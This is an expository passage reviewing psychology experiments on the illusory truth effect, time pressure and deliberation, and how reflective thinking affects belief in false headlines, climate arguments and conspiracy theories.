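A trivia statement such as "It takes 14 days for a wombat to digest a meal" is much shorter than a news story, so experimenters can let people take it in before putting them under time pressure. *Judging fast and slow* (Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann, 2021) reports three experiments that did this, giving people about a second or less to answer "true" or "false". The experiments tested whether time pressure strengthens the repetition effect, which makes familiar claims seem truer.

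Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino first reported the illusory truth effect in 1977, after asking people to rate trivia statements in three sessions two weeks apart. Most later experiments are shorter. People see some statements while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting they are, and then judge the truth of a mixture of old and new statements. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for small studies with weak results that appear to be missing from the literature.

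### Ease or coherence

The most widely accepted explanation is that people find a repeated statement easier to process and take that ease, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign of truth. People also tend to give more credence to statements that rhyme or whose text stands out clearly from its background, though repetition has a stronger effect. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that giving repeated claims more credence makes people's beliefs more accurate if the source usually tells the truth.

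A repeated claim feels easy to process at once, while searching memory for relevant facts seems to take time and effort. If so, hurried people should rely more on this feeling and less on knowledge, and repetition should have a larger effect on their judgements.

Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, proposed instead that the more memories a sentence brings to mind, and the better they fit together, the truer it seems. For example, "Van Gogh painted *Starry Night* in Saint-Rémy" brings to mind the reader's memories of the painter, the painting and the town. Reading the sentence once links the three in memory, so it seems truer the next time. Learning about Van Gogh from a book creates the same kind of link. Repetition and knowledge therefore work through the same associative process, and time pressure should not favour one over the other.

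Nadarevic and her co-authors expected time pressure to strengthen the effect. They began their experiments before Unkelbach and Rom published the referential theory, so they did not set out to test it.

### Three experiments at the University of Mannheim

In the first experiment, 70 students guessed whether a man or a woman had written each of 80 statements, a task meant to distract them from whether the statements were true. After a five-minute break, they judged whether 40 of these statements and 40 new ones were true. Each statement was on the screen for three seconds before the words "true" and "false" appeared. Half of the students then had 650 milliseconds to press a key, while the others had no time limit and were told to think carefully.

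In the second experiment, 149 students heard the statements through headphones, because three seconds may be too short for slow readers and long enough for fast readers to make up their minds. The hurried group had one second to answer after each statement ended. The other group had to wait a second before answering and could then take as long as they liked. Half of the statements were easy (more than 80 per cent of people in a pre-test had classified them correctly) and half were difficult (fewer than 60 per cent had).

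The researchers preregistered the third experiment, which gave each student in the hurried group a personal deadline. A computer first timed every student on 20 statements, and those in the hurried group then had to answer faster than they had on 80 per cent of those statements. The students had earlier read the repeated statements in different words, so they could not recognise them from their opening words. Other statements contradicted what the students had read. For example, a student who had read that Isaac Newton discovered gravity might now hear that Galileo did. The researchers had planned for 148 participants but had only 98 because the pandemic closed the laboratory.

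| Experiment | Deadline | Average answer time, hurried and unhurried | "True" answers, repeated | "True" answers, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.65 s | 0.35 s and 2.33 s | 61% | 51% |
| Second | 1 s | 0.42 s and 1.37 s (after a 1 s wait) | 57% | 52% |
| Third | 0.78 s on average | 0.34 s and 2.21 s | 59% | 48% |

Repetition made people answer "true" more often in all three experiments, and haste did not reliably change the size of this effect in any of them. Across the three experiments, the effect was 0.45 standard deviations in the hurried groups and 0.54 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results were about 16 times more likely if haste has no influence on the effect than if it strengthens it.

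Familiarity with the topic did not make students more likely to call a statement true when it contradicted something they had read. They judged 46 per cent of these statements true, compared with 48 per cent of new statements. The referential theory predicts this, because it holds that a statement seems truer only if the memories it brings to mind fit together.

These results do not rule out the fluency account, however. In the first experiment, unhurried students judged repeated statements 594 milliseconds faster than new ones, but hurried students only 45 milliseconds faster. Nadarevic and colleagues accept that haste may have made the difference in ease harder to notice. If hurried people relied more on ease but noticed the difference less, the two changes could have cancelled out.

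A similar cancellation is possible in the drift-diffusion model. Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to the answers of 75 people in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*. They found that repetition gave "true" a head start and also made evidence for "true" build up faster. When people decide quickly, the head start tends to matter more and the faster build-up less.

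### What haste did to accuracy

The paper's second and third experiments also tested whether haste makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. The researchers found no significant difference between the hurried and unhurried groups in either experiment. In the second, students judged 67 per cent of the true statements and 42 per cent of the false ones to be true. All of this discrimination came from the easy statements, because students did no better than chance on the difficult ones, whether or not they had time to think.

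The drift-diffusion model shows why more time could not help with the difficult claims. If someone knows nothing relevant to a wombat's digestion, *v* (the rate at which evidence builds up) is 0. She accumulates only noise, so she will be right half the time however long she thinks.

If what people know favours the wrong answer, *v* is negative and further thought makes them less accurate, as the coherence account also implies. The statements in the first experiment seem to have been slightly misleading in this way. Students judged 61 per cent of the false statements to be true but only 52 per cent of the true statements, so they were right about 46 per cent of the time.

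People can sometimes work out whether a statement is true from related facts. But for the first experiment, the researchers chose statements with pre-test ratings near the middle of the scale, which excluded most of the statements that people could have worked out this way.

The easy statements are a fairer test of the effect of time pressure, because students had relevant knowledge to use. Nadarevic and her co-authors conclude that people can retrieve such knowledge quickly and without effort. In the third experiment, both groups answered easy statements faster than difficult ones, which is hard to explain if using knowledge is slow. Richter and his colleagues had also found that people can quickly reject a falsehood when they have firm knowledge of the subject.

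However, the experiments could easily have missed a drop in accuracy as large as the one in the headline experiment, where a six-second deadline lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. The test statistics from the second trivia experiment imply a standard error of about one point for the difference in accuracy between the groups. If haste had lowered accuracy by three points on the easy statements and not at all on the difficult ones, overall accuracy would have fallen by only 1.5 points. An experiment of this size would have detected such a drop between a third and half of the time, depending on the test. The third experiment had fewer participants and was less precise.

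Trivia claims and headlines may also require different kinds of judgement. Someone either remembers who discovered gravity or doesn't, which takes one step. Few readers know whether the event in a headline took place, so they have to combine what they know about the people involved, the outlet and how such stories usually turn out. That could well take longer than half a second, but no participant in these experiments judged both kinds of claim.

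Haste also changed response bias in the second experiment. Hurried students answered "true" 56 per cent of the time and unhurried students 52 per cent. If discrimination was the same in both groups, this difference is a shift in *c* of about 0.1 towards "true", as large as the one in the two-response experiment. The Spinozan hypothesis predicts a shift in that direction, but the first and third experiments showed no reliable shift.

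### Thinking while the statement plays

The deadlines were extremely short, but they began only when the statement had ended. The recordings in the second experiment lasted four seconds on average, and students could think while they listened. The hurried group answered about 4.5 seconds after the recording started, and the unhurried group about 6.4 seconds after. The hurried group therefore had roughly 70 per cent as much time as the other, a much milder restriction than a one-second deadline appears to be.

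A second experiment by Stump and colleagues suggests that people do start gathering evidence before they see the answer they have to judge. They showed 81 people a question, followed by a one-word answer to judge as true or false. Repetition affected how fast evidence built up only when the analysis included the time people spent reading the question as well as the time they spent on the answer.

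The contradictory statements in the third trivia experiment gave students a reason to listen to the end, but a listener can form a provisional opinion and revise it at the last word. Nadarevic and her co-authors accept that listening and judging may overlap. They argue correctly that this would not count against the referential theory, but it does weaken the evidence that deliberation is unnecessary. An average answer time of about a third of a second leaves little time to do more than press a key, so many students had probably decided by the time the recording stopped.

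### Careful judgement with a free memory

A memory load avoids this problem, because it can occupy people while they read or listen as well as while they answer. Garcia-Marques, Silva and Mello (2016) used one in *Judging the Truth-Value of a Statement*. In their experiment, 113 students heard 26 statements and rated how interesting they were, then memorised a string of eight characters. Half wrote the string down before judging the truth of 10 repeated and 10 new statements, and the other half had to remember it until they had finished. The researchers also asked some students for their first intuitive judgement and others for a careful and accurate one.

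The table shows how much more often students rated repeated statements as true than new ones, in percentage points.

| Instruction | String kept in mind | String written down first |
|---|---|---|
| Answer intuitively | 33.5 | 39.3 |
| Judge carefully | 39.6 | 24.7 |

The repetition effect was smaller only among students who had both a reason to be careful and nothing else to hold in memory, and even for them it was large. The evidence for this difference is modest (*p* = 0.020, with about 28 students in each group). A dual-process account predicts an equally large effect in the other three groups, which did not differ reliably.

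It is also unclear whether the careful students were more accurate, because the researchers did not record which statements were true. Someone who relies less on repetition will believe fewer repeated falsehoods but may also believe fewer repeated truths.

Without a deadline, people can make up for a memory load by taking longer to answer. This may have happened in a follow-up with 62 women, which varied the colour of the text instead of repetition. Those told to answer intuitively took 5.1 seconds per statement if their memory was free and 8.9 seconds if it was loaded. Bago and his co-authors prevented this slowdown in their experiment on news headlines by adding a deadline.

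Other studies suggest that a general tendency to deliberate gives little protection against the effect of repetition. De keersmaecker, Dunning and colleagues (2020) combined seven studies in *Investigating the Robustness of the Illusory Truth Effect Across Individual Differences* and found no overall link between the size of a person's repetition effect and their intelligence, CRT score or preferred style of thinking. But most of these studies measured each person's effect from only 10 repeated and 10 new statements, and unreliable scores make correlations look weaker than they are. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as 0.30 × √(0.3 × 0.8), or about 0.15. *A Psychometrics of Individual Differences in the Truth Effect* attributes the field's inconsistent results to this kind of unreliable measurement.

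Knowledge also gives only partial protection against the effect of repetition. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition increased belief even in statements people knew to be false. Nadarevic and her co-authors likewise found a repetition effect for easy statements, though it was smaller than for difficult ones.

### Judging truth at the first encounter

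Thinking about a claim when you first see it can have a larger effect than thinking about it later. Dustin Calvillo and Thomas Smelter tested this with news headlines in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*. Some participants first rated how interesting 16 headlines were, and others rated how truthful they were. Everyone then rated the accuracy of those headlines and 16 new ones. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in the first experiment, which had 172 people, so the researchers ran a second with 403.

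In the second experiment, first asking people to rate headlines for truthfulness almost removed the effect of repetition on belief in false news. Among people who had first rated headlines for interest, false headlines received an average accuracy rating of 2.07 out of 4 if they were new and 2.28 if they were repeated. Among those who had first rated truthfulness, the averages were 2.17 and 2.18.

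Answering the early question about truthfulness did not make people better at telling repeated true headlines from repeated false ones. Average ratings of the two differed by 0.62 in the group that had rated interest and by 0.61 in the group that had rated truthfulness. The early question also reduced the increase in belief that repetition had produced for true headlines. These difference scores have the weaknesses that Higham and his co-authors describe, but they show no improvement in discrimination.

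To reduce the repetition effect, people apparently have to consider whether a statement is true when they first see it, not just think about it more. In one experiment by Unkelbach and Rom, people who described how each statement related to themselves later showed a larger repetition effect than people who had only noted which side of the screen it was on. The referential theory can explain this, because thinking about what a statement means creates more links in memory.

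It is less clear whether people also need to know the answer. Calvillo and Smelter describe earlier experiments by Brashier and colleagues, in which rating claims for truthfulness at first exposure removed the repetition effect only if people had the relevant knowledge. But *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) used claims about invented brands, which nobody could have known to be true or false. People who had only read the claims showed the usual repetition effect. In a separate experiment, people who had judged whether the claims were true at first exposure showed none. Perhaps those people had become wary of the claims, or remembered doubting them.

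Participants in these experiments could take their time when they first encountered a claim, but people scrolling through a feed often can't or don't. Nadarevic and colleagues propose rushing people at the first encounter instead, to test whether a quick judgement of truth still protects them when they see the claim again.

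## Conspiracy theories and climate arguments judged twice

Climate change and famous assassinations are good subjects for testing the coherence account because most people already have beliefs about them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows why it can be reasonable for people to judge new claims by their existing beliefs, even when this moves their beliefs further apart.

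### How careful readers can move apart

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), illustrate the rule with Jane, who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a political statement is true. She then receives a signal saying "true", and she knows that such signals are right two times in three. Her new probability should be

$$\frac{0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{3}} = 0.75$$

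Someone who started at 10 per cent should move to 18 per cent. Both people become more confident that the statement is true, so the rule in this form can't explain why careful thought would push them in opposite directions. But Jane knew how reliable her signal was, whereas someone reading an argument usually has to judge the writer's reliability partly from what the writer says.

Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that recent global warming is mostly natural, while Colin thinks the chance is 90 per cent. Both read an article by an unknown writer arguing that the warming is mostly natural. Before reading it, both think the writer is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. They assume that a reliable writer reaches the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time and that an unreliable one picks a side at random.

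For Ruth, the probability that a reliable writer would argue for natural warming is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the probability that an unreliable one would is 0.5. Her estimate of the chance that this writer is reliable therefore falls from 50 per cent to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.5), or 26 per cent. For Colin, the probability that a reliable writer would argue for natural warming is 0.82, so his estimate rises from 50 to 62 per cent. Their estimates were the same at the start and now differ by 36 percentage points.

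Their beliefs about the climate have still moved slightly closer together. Ruth now gives natural warming a 21 per cent chance and Colin 95 per cent. Real people can show the same combination. Tappin and his co-authors describe a 1987 study in which Kunda had people read research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research more negatively than other people, but they still became considerably more worried about getting the disease.

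Ruth's and Colin's beliefs about the climate can diverge only if they start with different amounts of trust and suspect that some writers mislead. Suppose that unreliable writers argue for the wrong side 80 per cent of the time, and that Ruth gives the article's writer a 20 per cent chance of being reliable while Colin gives him 70 per cent. The article then lowers Ruth's probability of natural warming from 10 to 5 per cent and raises Colin's from 90 to 95. Neither has reasoned badly, although at least one of them started from bad information.

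This kind of reasoning is hard to tell from bias. In the original example, Ruth might have lowered her trust in the writer to 26 per cent and then used that lower figure to discount the same article. She would have counted her prior belief twice and moved to only 15 per cent instead of 21. But she would have given the article the same low rating either way, so a researcher who recorded only the rating couldn't tell which she had done.

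Tappin and his co-authors avoided this problem by measuring beliefs before and after the evidence. They had 501 Americans judge 16 political statements, gave them signals like Jane's, and asked them to judge the statements again. People with higher CRT scores tended to end up closer to the answers that Bayes' rule gives. The correlation between CRT score and distance from those answers was −0.20 when the researchers measured distance in percentage points, but only −0.06, which could be chance, when they used ratios.

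High scorers also responded more than low scorers to signals that favoured their party and less to signals that didn't. Low scorers departed from Bayes' rule by responding too little to welcome signals and too much to unwelcome ones, so this difference isn't evidence of partisan bias among high scorers, although it looks like it. The study fits the idea that reflective people combine evidence with prior beliefs more correctly. It doesn't show that deliberation is the reason, since the researchers didn't vary how much anyone thought.

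### Climate arguments under a 28-second limit

Bago and colleagues varied time pressure in two studies with 1,007 and 1,266 Americans. Each participant read three arguments that humans are causing harmful climate change and three against, taken from a website that collects arguments on public controversies, and rated their agreement with each from 0 to 100. One group used the two-response method, with 28 seconds per argument for the first answer, and the other answered once without restrictions. Because a first answer can anchor the second, the researchers based their main conclusions on the difference between the hurried first answers and the single unhurried ones.

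They also asked everyone about party and about belief in human-caused climate change. Party and belief were only moderately correlated (0.34 and 0.44), and most Republicans in the samples accepted that humans contribute to climate change.

The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who could deliberate, with the first study's figure before the second's.

| Reader's prior belief | Arguments against human-caused change | Arguments for it |
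|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | −8.1 and −8.5 | +1.5 and +0.1 |
| Doubts it | +13.2 and +10.1 | +3.1 and +0.3 |

Time to think made people who accept the scientific consensus on climate change less impressed by arguments against it, and made doubters more impressed by these arguments. The extra time had no detectable effect on how either group rated arguments for the consensus.

Republicans provide the clearest test of these accounts. Those who doubted human-caused climate change agreed with arguments against it about 14 points more when they could deliberate, which contradicts the classical account. Those who accepted it agreed with those arguments about 6 points less, whereas the motivated reasoning account predicts that they would agree more. Only the coherence account predicts both results. Once the researchers took belief into account, deliberation did not reliably strengthen the influence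 of party in either study.

The published *p*-values imply that moving from political neutrality to strong Republicanism could have increased the effect of deliberation by as much as about 8 points in either study. The corresponding estimates for belief were 16 and 14 points. Deliberation clearly magnified the influence of belief, and it may also have magnified the influence of party by a smaller amount.

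Average results can hide all this because they depend on the mix of participants. Deliberation moved ratings an average of about 5 points towards the scientific consensus, as the classical account would predict, but only about 15 per cent of participants doubted human-caused climate change. In a population with more doubters, the same effects on individuals could produce an average shift in the other direction.

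### Why only the contrary arguments?

The coherence account also predicts that deliberation will change how people rate arguments for human-caused climate change, but deliberation didn't change those ratings. Bago and colleagues suggest that people had met these arguments before and already had opinions about them, so they had little left to work out. To check this, the researchers asked another 4,733 people how familiar the arguments were. Average familiarity was 53 out of 100 for the arguments for human-caused change and 42 for those against it. The less familiar an argument was, the more deliberation strengthened the influence of prior belief on its rating (a correlation of −0.64 across arguments).

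This is good evidence that familiarity matters, but most of the familiar arguments were on one side of the debate. Some other difference between the two sides, such as how technical or surprising their arguments were, could produce a similar correlation.

Familiarity would also matter if hurried readers hadn't finished the arguments, because a reader can recognise a familiar argument from its first line but has to read an unfamiliar one before she can compare it with anything. The researchers set the time limit at the average reading time in a pre-test, and participants had to both read and answer within it. One of the contrary arguments has about 170 words, which takes roughly 40 seconds at an ordinary reading speed. Under time pressure, people who accepted human-caused climate change agreed with the contrary arguments *more* than doubters did, which is odd unless many of them hadn't fully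 taken in what they were reading. Part of the apparent effect of deliberation may therefore be an effect of comprehension.

A different objection is that people were defending their beliefs rather than trying to be accurate. Bago and colleagues accept that their results can't rule this out. They reply that people should hold their firmest views about familiar arguments, so if they were defending those views, deliberation should have mattered most for familiar arguments, but it mattered least. They add that people rely on prior beliefs in the same way when they judge abstract logic problems, where they have nothing to defend. The first reply is only moderately convincing, because someone with a ready-made rebuttal to a familiar argument can defend her view without time to think.

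If people are reasoning honestly from what they believe, urging doubters to think harder will not help and may make things worse. Bago and colleagues recommend giving people accurate climate information over a long period, so that they have better beliefs to reason from.

### Scrambled sentences and a hard-to-read font

The evidence on conspiracy theories seemed at first to favour the classical account more strongly. Reflective people believe them somewhat less, with an average correlation of −0.19 across 145 samples in a meta-analysis by Yelbuz, Madan and Alper, *Reflective thinking predicts lower conspiracy beliefs*. Swami, Voracek and colleagues (2014), in *Analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories*, reported experiments in which prompting people to think analytically lowered their belief.

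In one of these experiments, 112 London students rated 15 conspiracy theories on a nine-point scale. About five weeks later, they rearranged jumbled words into sentences and then rated the theories again. For half of the students, some of the jumbled sets contained words such as "analyse", "ponder" and "rational". Average belief in this group fell from 3.21 to 2.63, while in the group with neutral words it fell from 3.27 to 3.20. The final ratings of the two groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations.

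Two other experiments used a questionnaire in a pale, curly font, based on the idea that people process text more carefully when it is hard to read. Students who received it expressed less belief in conspiracy theories than those who had an ordinary font, by 0.49 standard deviations. Members of the London public who received it also expressed less belief, both in conspiracy theories in general (0.42) and in those about the city's 2005 bombings (0.34).

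In their paper on conspiracy theories, Bago and colleagues object that other researchers had failed to reproduce the effects of similar primes on other kinds of judgement. They add that the students may have taken words like "rational" as a hint about which answers the experimenters would approve of. None of the students guessed the hypothesis when asked afterwards, but people can respond to a hint without knowing what the study is about.

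The third objection is that every statement described a conspiracy, so a general rise in scepticism would have looked like better discrimination. Swami and colleagues conceded that they couldn't rule this out.

The choice of theories also affects the correlations. Imhoff and Bertlich (2024), in *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?*, describe a German study that used invented conspiracy theories, some plausible and some not. People with lower CRT scores believed the implausible ones more, but scores were not associated with belief in the plausible ones. Reflective people may be good at rejecting implausible stories in general, whether or not the stories involve a conspiracy.

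*No evidence that priming analytic thinking reduces belief in conspiracy theories* (Većkalov, Gligorić and Petrović, 2024) repeated the sentence experiment with 302 people and the public font experiment with 488. Neither technique lowered belief in conspiracy theories, but they didn't make people think more analytically either, so the replications don't show whether thinking harder would lower belief. They do mean that the 2014 experiments are no longer good evidence that it would.

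### Who killed Princess Diana?

Bago and colleagues tried to answer all three objections by restricting deliberation instead of priming it, and by including true explanations. In their first study, 1,028 people recruited through Mechanical Turk read about nine well-known events, including the Moon landing, the murder of John F. Kennedy and the death of Princess Diana.

Each person saw one of three explanations of each event. For Diana's death, the official explanation was that her driver was drunk and speeding. The conspiratorial one was that British intelligence had killed her on behalf of the royal family. The third, which the researchers called a refutation, listed supposed flaws in the official explanation, such as the time it took to get her to hospital, without offering an alternative.

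As in the climate studies, one group (653 people) answered twice and the other (375) answered once. The texts were long, so the deadlines ranged from 31 to 62 seconds, depending on how long people in a pre-test took to read about each event. Fast readers may therefore have had plenty of time to deliberate.

The second study, with 1,000 people, made deliberation harder. Participants first read the background to an event for as long as they liked, and the deadline of about 15 seconds applied only to the explanation that followed. The researchers also chose less familiar theories, such as the claim that environmental extremists blew up the Deepwater Horizon oil rig in 2010. They asked participants how accurate each explanation was, instead of how much they agreed with it, as in the first study.

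The researchers measured discrimination as the gap between ratings of official and conspiratorial explanations. In the first study, this gap was 0.06 standard deviations wider among people who could deliberate (95 per cent confidence interval −0.06 to 0.18), which is consistent with no effect. In the second, it was 0.16 wider (0.05 to 0.26). The second study's coefficients imply that deliberation lowered ratings of conspiratorial explanations by about 0.20 and those of official ones by only 0.04, much as it had reduced belief in false headlines but not in true ones. Deliberation did not reliably change how well people separated official explanations from refutations in either study.

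There is only weak evidence that thinking helps with new conspiracy theories but not with famous ones, about which people have already made up their minds. The two estimates differ by 0.10, about 1.2 standard errors, and the studies used different deadlines and questions. When the researchers compared the same people's first and second answers, the pattern reversed, with a significant improvement in the first study and none in the second. A small benefit in both studies would fit the data about as well as a benefit only for new theories.

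### Improvement at both extremes

To measure conspiratorial outlook, the researchers asked participants, before they read anything, how far they agreed that small groups secretly manipulate world events and that powerful people hide important information from the public. If the coherence account is right, deliberation should improve discrimination in people who reject such ideas and worsen it in people who accept them.

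In the second study, the researchers divided people into four groups by outlook. The table shows how much the gap between ratings of official and conspiratorial explanations changed in each group.

| Conspiratorial outlook | Effect of deliberation | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | +0.50 | 0.15 to 0.84 |
| Lower middle | +0.10 | −0.05 to 0.26 |
| Upper middle | −0.01 | −0.14 to 0.11 |
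| Highest quarter | +0.38 | 0.05 to 0.70 |

The first three rows fit the coherence account fairly well, because the benefit shrinks as people become more conspiratorial. The last row contradicts it, because the account predicts that the most conspiratorial people would get worse at the task, and they got better. The classical account is consistent with the last row but not with the middle two, because it doesn't explain why thinking would help only people with strong opinions.

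Bago and colleagues suggest that people in the middle may not care much whether such stories are true, and so gain nothing from extra time. That would make sense if these people were undecided, but most participants leaned towards the conspiratorial answers, so someone in the middle of this sample may well have thought that secret plots are probably common.

The real problem may be the measure of outlook. In the climate studies, the researchers asked about the issue the arguments disputed, but here they asked about conspiracies in general. A person can be sure that governments hide things without having any opinion about an oil rig. When she has time to think, she may compare the story about environmental extremists with what she knows of oil drilling and find it unconvincing. This would fit the coherence account, but she would be relying on beliefs that the researchers didn't measure.

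Some of the people in the highest quarter may not be committed conspiracy theorists. On both questions, agreeing counted as a conspiratorial answer, and people who agreed also tended to agree more with every explanation, including the official ones. Anyone who agrees with most statements would therefore have been placed in that quarter. Bago and colleagues add that people deeply committed to conspiracy theories may not take part in paid online research.

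The improvement in the highest quarter also needs replication before anyone bases a theory on it. The researchers divided people into quarters only after seeing the data, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. They report that the comparison of first and second answers also showed consistent benefits only at the extremes. For refutations, the estimates were again largest in the outer quarters in both studies, but none was statistically significant. A better test would be to ask people what they believe about each event some weeks beforehand, and then check whether deliberation moves their ratings towards those answers.

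## Instructions and exercises meant to make people think

Bago and colleagues restricted deliberation because earlier attempts to encourage it, such as priming people with words like "rational", had proved unreliable. A deadline reduces thinking time for everyone who obeys it, but the effect of an instruction to think carefully depends on the person. People may ignore it, they may already be thinking as much as they are willing to, or they may think harder but look for ways to defend the answer they already have.

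The drift-diffusion model can help explain why an instruction to think has no effect. In the earlier example, a viewer who demanded a fifth less evidence before answering fell from 73 per cent correct to 69. If she demands a fifth more, her accuracy rises by nearly as much, to 77 per cent, though she takes about 40 per cent longer. On this model, people who don't improve when asked to think either didn't gather more evidence or had no more to gather. The viewer in the model never runs out of evidence, but someone judging a headline may soon run out of relevant things to remember.

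### Waiting, trying and learning

Isler and Yilmaz's experiment on reasoning problems allows a direct comparison between techniques that restrict thinking and techniques meant to increase it. The table gives average scores, calculated from the published distributions, and their differences from the control groups' averages, measured in standard deviations.

| Technique | Correct answers out of 5 | Difference | Median time on the questions |
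|---|---|---|---|
| None (control groups) | 2.24 | | about 90 s |
| Instruction to use emotion | 1.44 | −0.53 | 76 s |
| Five-second deadline | 1.53 | −0.46 | 37 s |
| Harder memory load | 1.87 | −0.23 | 79 s |
| Ten-second delay | 2.22 | −0.01 | 100 s |
| Twenty-second delay | 2.29 | +0.02 | 139 s |
| Instruction to use reason | 2.26 | +0.01 | 105 s |
| Payment for correct answers | 2.53 | +0.18 | 105 s |
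| Written justification | 2.55 | +0.19 | 389 s |
| Short training | 2.75 | +0.31 | 113 s |
| Long training | 3.17 | +0.58 | 127 s |

With the twenty-second delay, people spent about 50% longer on the questions than the control groups did. Every question also came with a reminder to consider the answer carefully, but scores did not improve. People who had the long training spent slightly less time on the questions than the delayed group and got almost one more right out of five. Knowledge from the training apparently mattered more than time spent on the questions.

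The long training began with three questions that illustrate typical mistakes, such as ignoring how common something is. After each question, participants saw the correct answer and an explanation of the mistake, and at the end they wrote a four-sentence summary of what they had learned. The short version gave the correct answers without the explanations and produced about half the gain.

People who had to justify each answer in writing took more than four times as long but scored only slightly higher. Justification was still the only technique that reliably reduced errors other than the tempting ones. In *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training*, an earlier experiment with 1,748 people, justification had a larger effect (0.47). Training also helped in that experiment, but a delay again did not.

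Each difference in the table has a margin of error of about 0.17, so small benefits may have gone undetected. The instruction to use reason could be nearly as effective as payment, but it is very unlikely to raise scores by as much as a five-second deadline lowers them.

Training may improve people's intuitions rather than make them deliberate more. *Debiasing System 1*, by Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, used the two-response method to test whether trained people correct a bad intuition or have a better one from the start. It found that training favoured logical intuitions over stereotypical ones, so some of the benefit came before any deliberation.

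It is uncertain whether such training would help with news. The reasoning puzzles have a few well-known traps, and a lesson lasting several minutes can prepare people for them. A false headline can be wrong in many ways, and people often need to know the subject to notice the mistake.

### Asking for reason or emotion

Martel, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news*, gave people instructions on how to think before showing them headlines. One group read that many people believe reason leads to good decisions, and that they should judge the headlines "by relying on reason, rather than emotion". Another group read the same message with reason and emotion swapped. In three of the four experiments, a third group received no advice about how to think. Across the four experiments, 3,884 participants rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 6 ("definitely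 true").

The researchers combined the four experiments in one statistical model, which gives these average ratings:

| Advice | False headlines | True headlines | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use emotion | 2.32 | 3.53 | 1.21 |
| None | 2.20 | 3.51 | 1.31 |
| Use reason | 2.23 | 3.55 | 1.32 |

Participants told to use reason were no better at telling true headlines from false ones than those given no instruction. The gap in belief between true and false headlines was almost identical in the two groups (*p* = 0.821), and judging by the standard errors of the other comparisons, a benefit of much more than 0.1 points is unlikely. The instruction to use emotion increased belief in false headlines compared with no instruction (*p* = 0.003). It also narrowed the gap (*p* = 0.048), but the evidence for this is weaker because the test across all three groups was not statistically significant (*p* =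 0.069).

One reason for the difference may be that people thought they were already using reason. Those given no instruction rated their use of reason at 3.90 on a scale from 1 to 5. Telling people to use reason raised this only to 4.14, while telling them to use emotion lowered it to 2.91.

Even the small increase may not reflect any change in thinking. In Isler and Yilmaz's experiment, the instruction to use reason raised people's ratings of how much they had reflected by 0.93 standard deviations, although their scores on the problems hardly changed. They may have believed they were reasoning more, or just reported doing what the researchers had asked. Researchers who rely on such ratings to check whether an instruction worked could therefore wrongly conclude that it had.

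Martel and colleagues argue that emotion increases belief in false news beyond the effect of reasoning less, partly because telling people to use reason made no difference. But that instruction probably didn't make people reason more, and the instruction to use emotion probably made them reason less, since it lowered scores on the reasoning problems more than any deadline did. If so, the results also fit the simpler idea that people believe more false headlines when they reason less.

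Martel and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions were heavy-handed and that participants may have tried to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. People asked to use their feelings might also have rated how much they liked a headline instead of how true it seemed. If so, we'd expect them to show a stronger preference than the other groups for headlines that suited their politics. The researchers found no reliable difference of this kind (*p* = 0.335), which counts somewhat against that explanation.

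The effect of emotion also varied with where participants were recruited. It appeared in the three experiments on Mechanical Turk but was essentially absent from a fourth, with 1,175 people from the survey platform Lucid. Participants on Lucid followed the instructions less closely, and many may have ignored them. However, the difference between the platforms was uncertain (*p* = 0.113), and the researchers had not preregistered the analysis that combined the experiments.

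The instruction to use reason might help some people more than others, but the evidence is weak. Among supporters of Donald Trump, the gap between true and false headlines was 1.12 points without advice and 1.26 with the instruction. Among supporters of Hillary Clinton, it was 1.86 without advice and 1.81 with the instruction. None of these differences between conditions was statistically significant, so they are at most a reason to run a larger experiment.

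### Weighing up a personal decision first

Telling participants how to judge headlines makes an experiment's purpose fairly obvious. Ludwig and Sommer (2024), in *Mindsets and politically motivated reasoning about fake news*, instead used an exercise unrelated to news. They based it on mindset theory, according to which people choosing a goal weigh evidence more openly than people already pursuing one, and carry this way of thinking over to the next task.

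The final sample had 497 Americans in three groups. One group thought of a personal problem they had not yet decided how to resolve, then listed the pros and cons of acting. Another planned when, where and how to pursue a goal they had already chosen. The third group did neither exercise. Everyone then judged ten true and eight false political headlines, spending about ten seconds on each.

Under the classical account, people who had weighed pros and cons should show less partisan bias, and under the motivated reasoning account they should show more. The researchers also expected the planning exercise to increase bias, because people pursuing a goal tend to shut out competing considerations.

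Neither exercise reliably changed the bias (*p* = 0.432). People in the group with no exercise accepted 62 per cent of the true headlines that suited their politics and 42 per cent of those that did not. Those who had weighed pros and cons accepted 60 and 40 per cent.

In an unplanned analysis, Ludwig and Sommer looked at false and true headlines separately. Weighing pros and cons lowered the odds of accepting a false headline by a quarter (odds ratio 0.75, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.57 to 0.98). This is not clear evidence of better detection of misinformation, because the estimated change in *d'*, which measures how well people tell true from false headlines, was only 0.07 (interval −0.05 to 0.20, *p* = 0.258). The threshold *c* rose by 0.08, a shift towards answering "false" that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.056).

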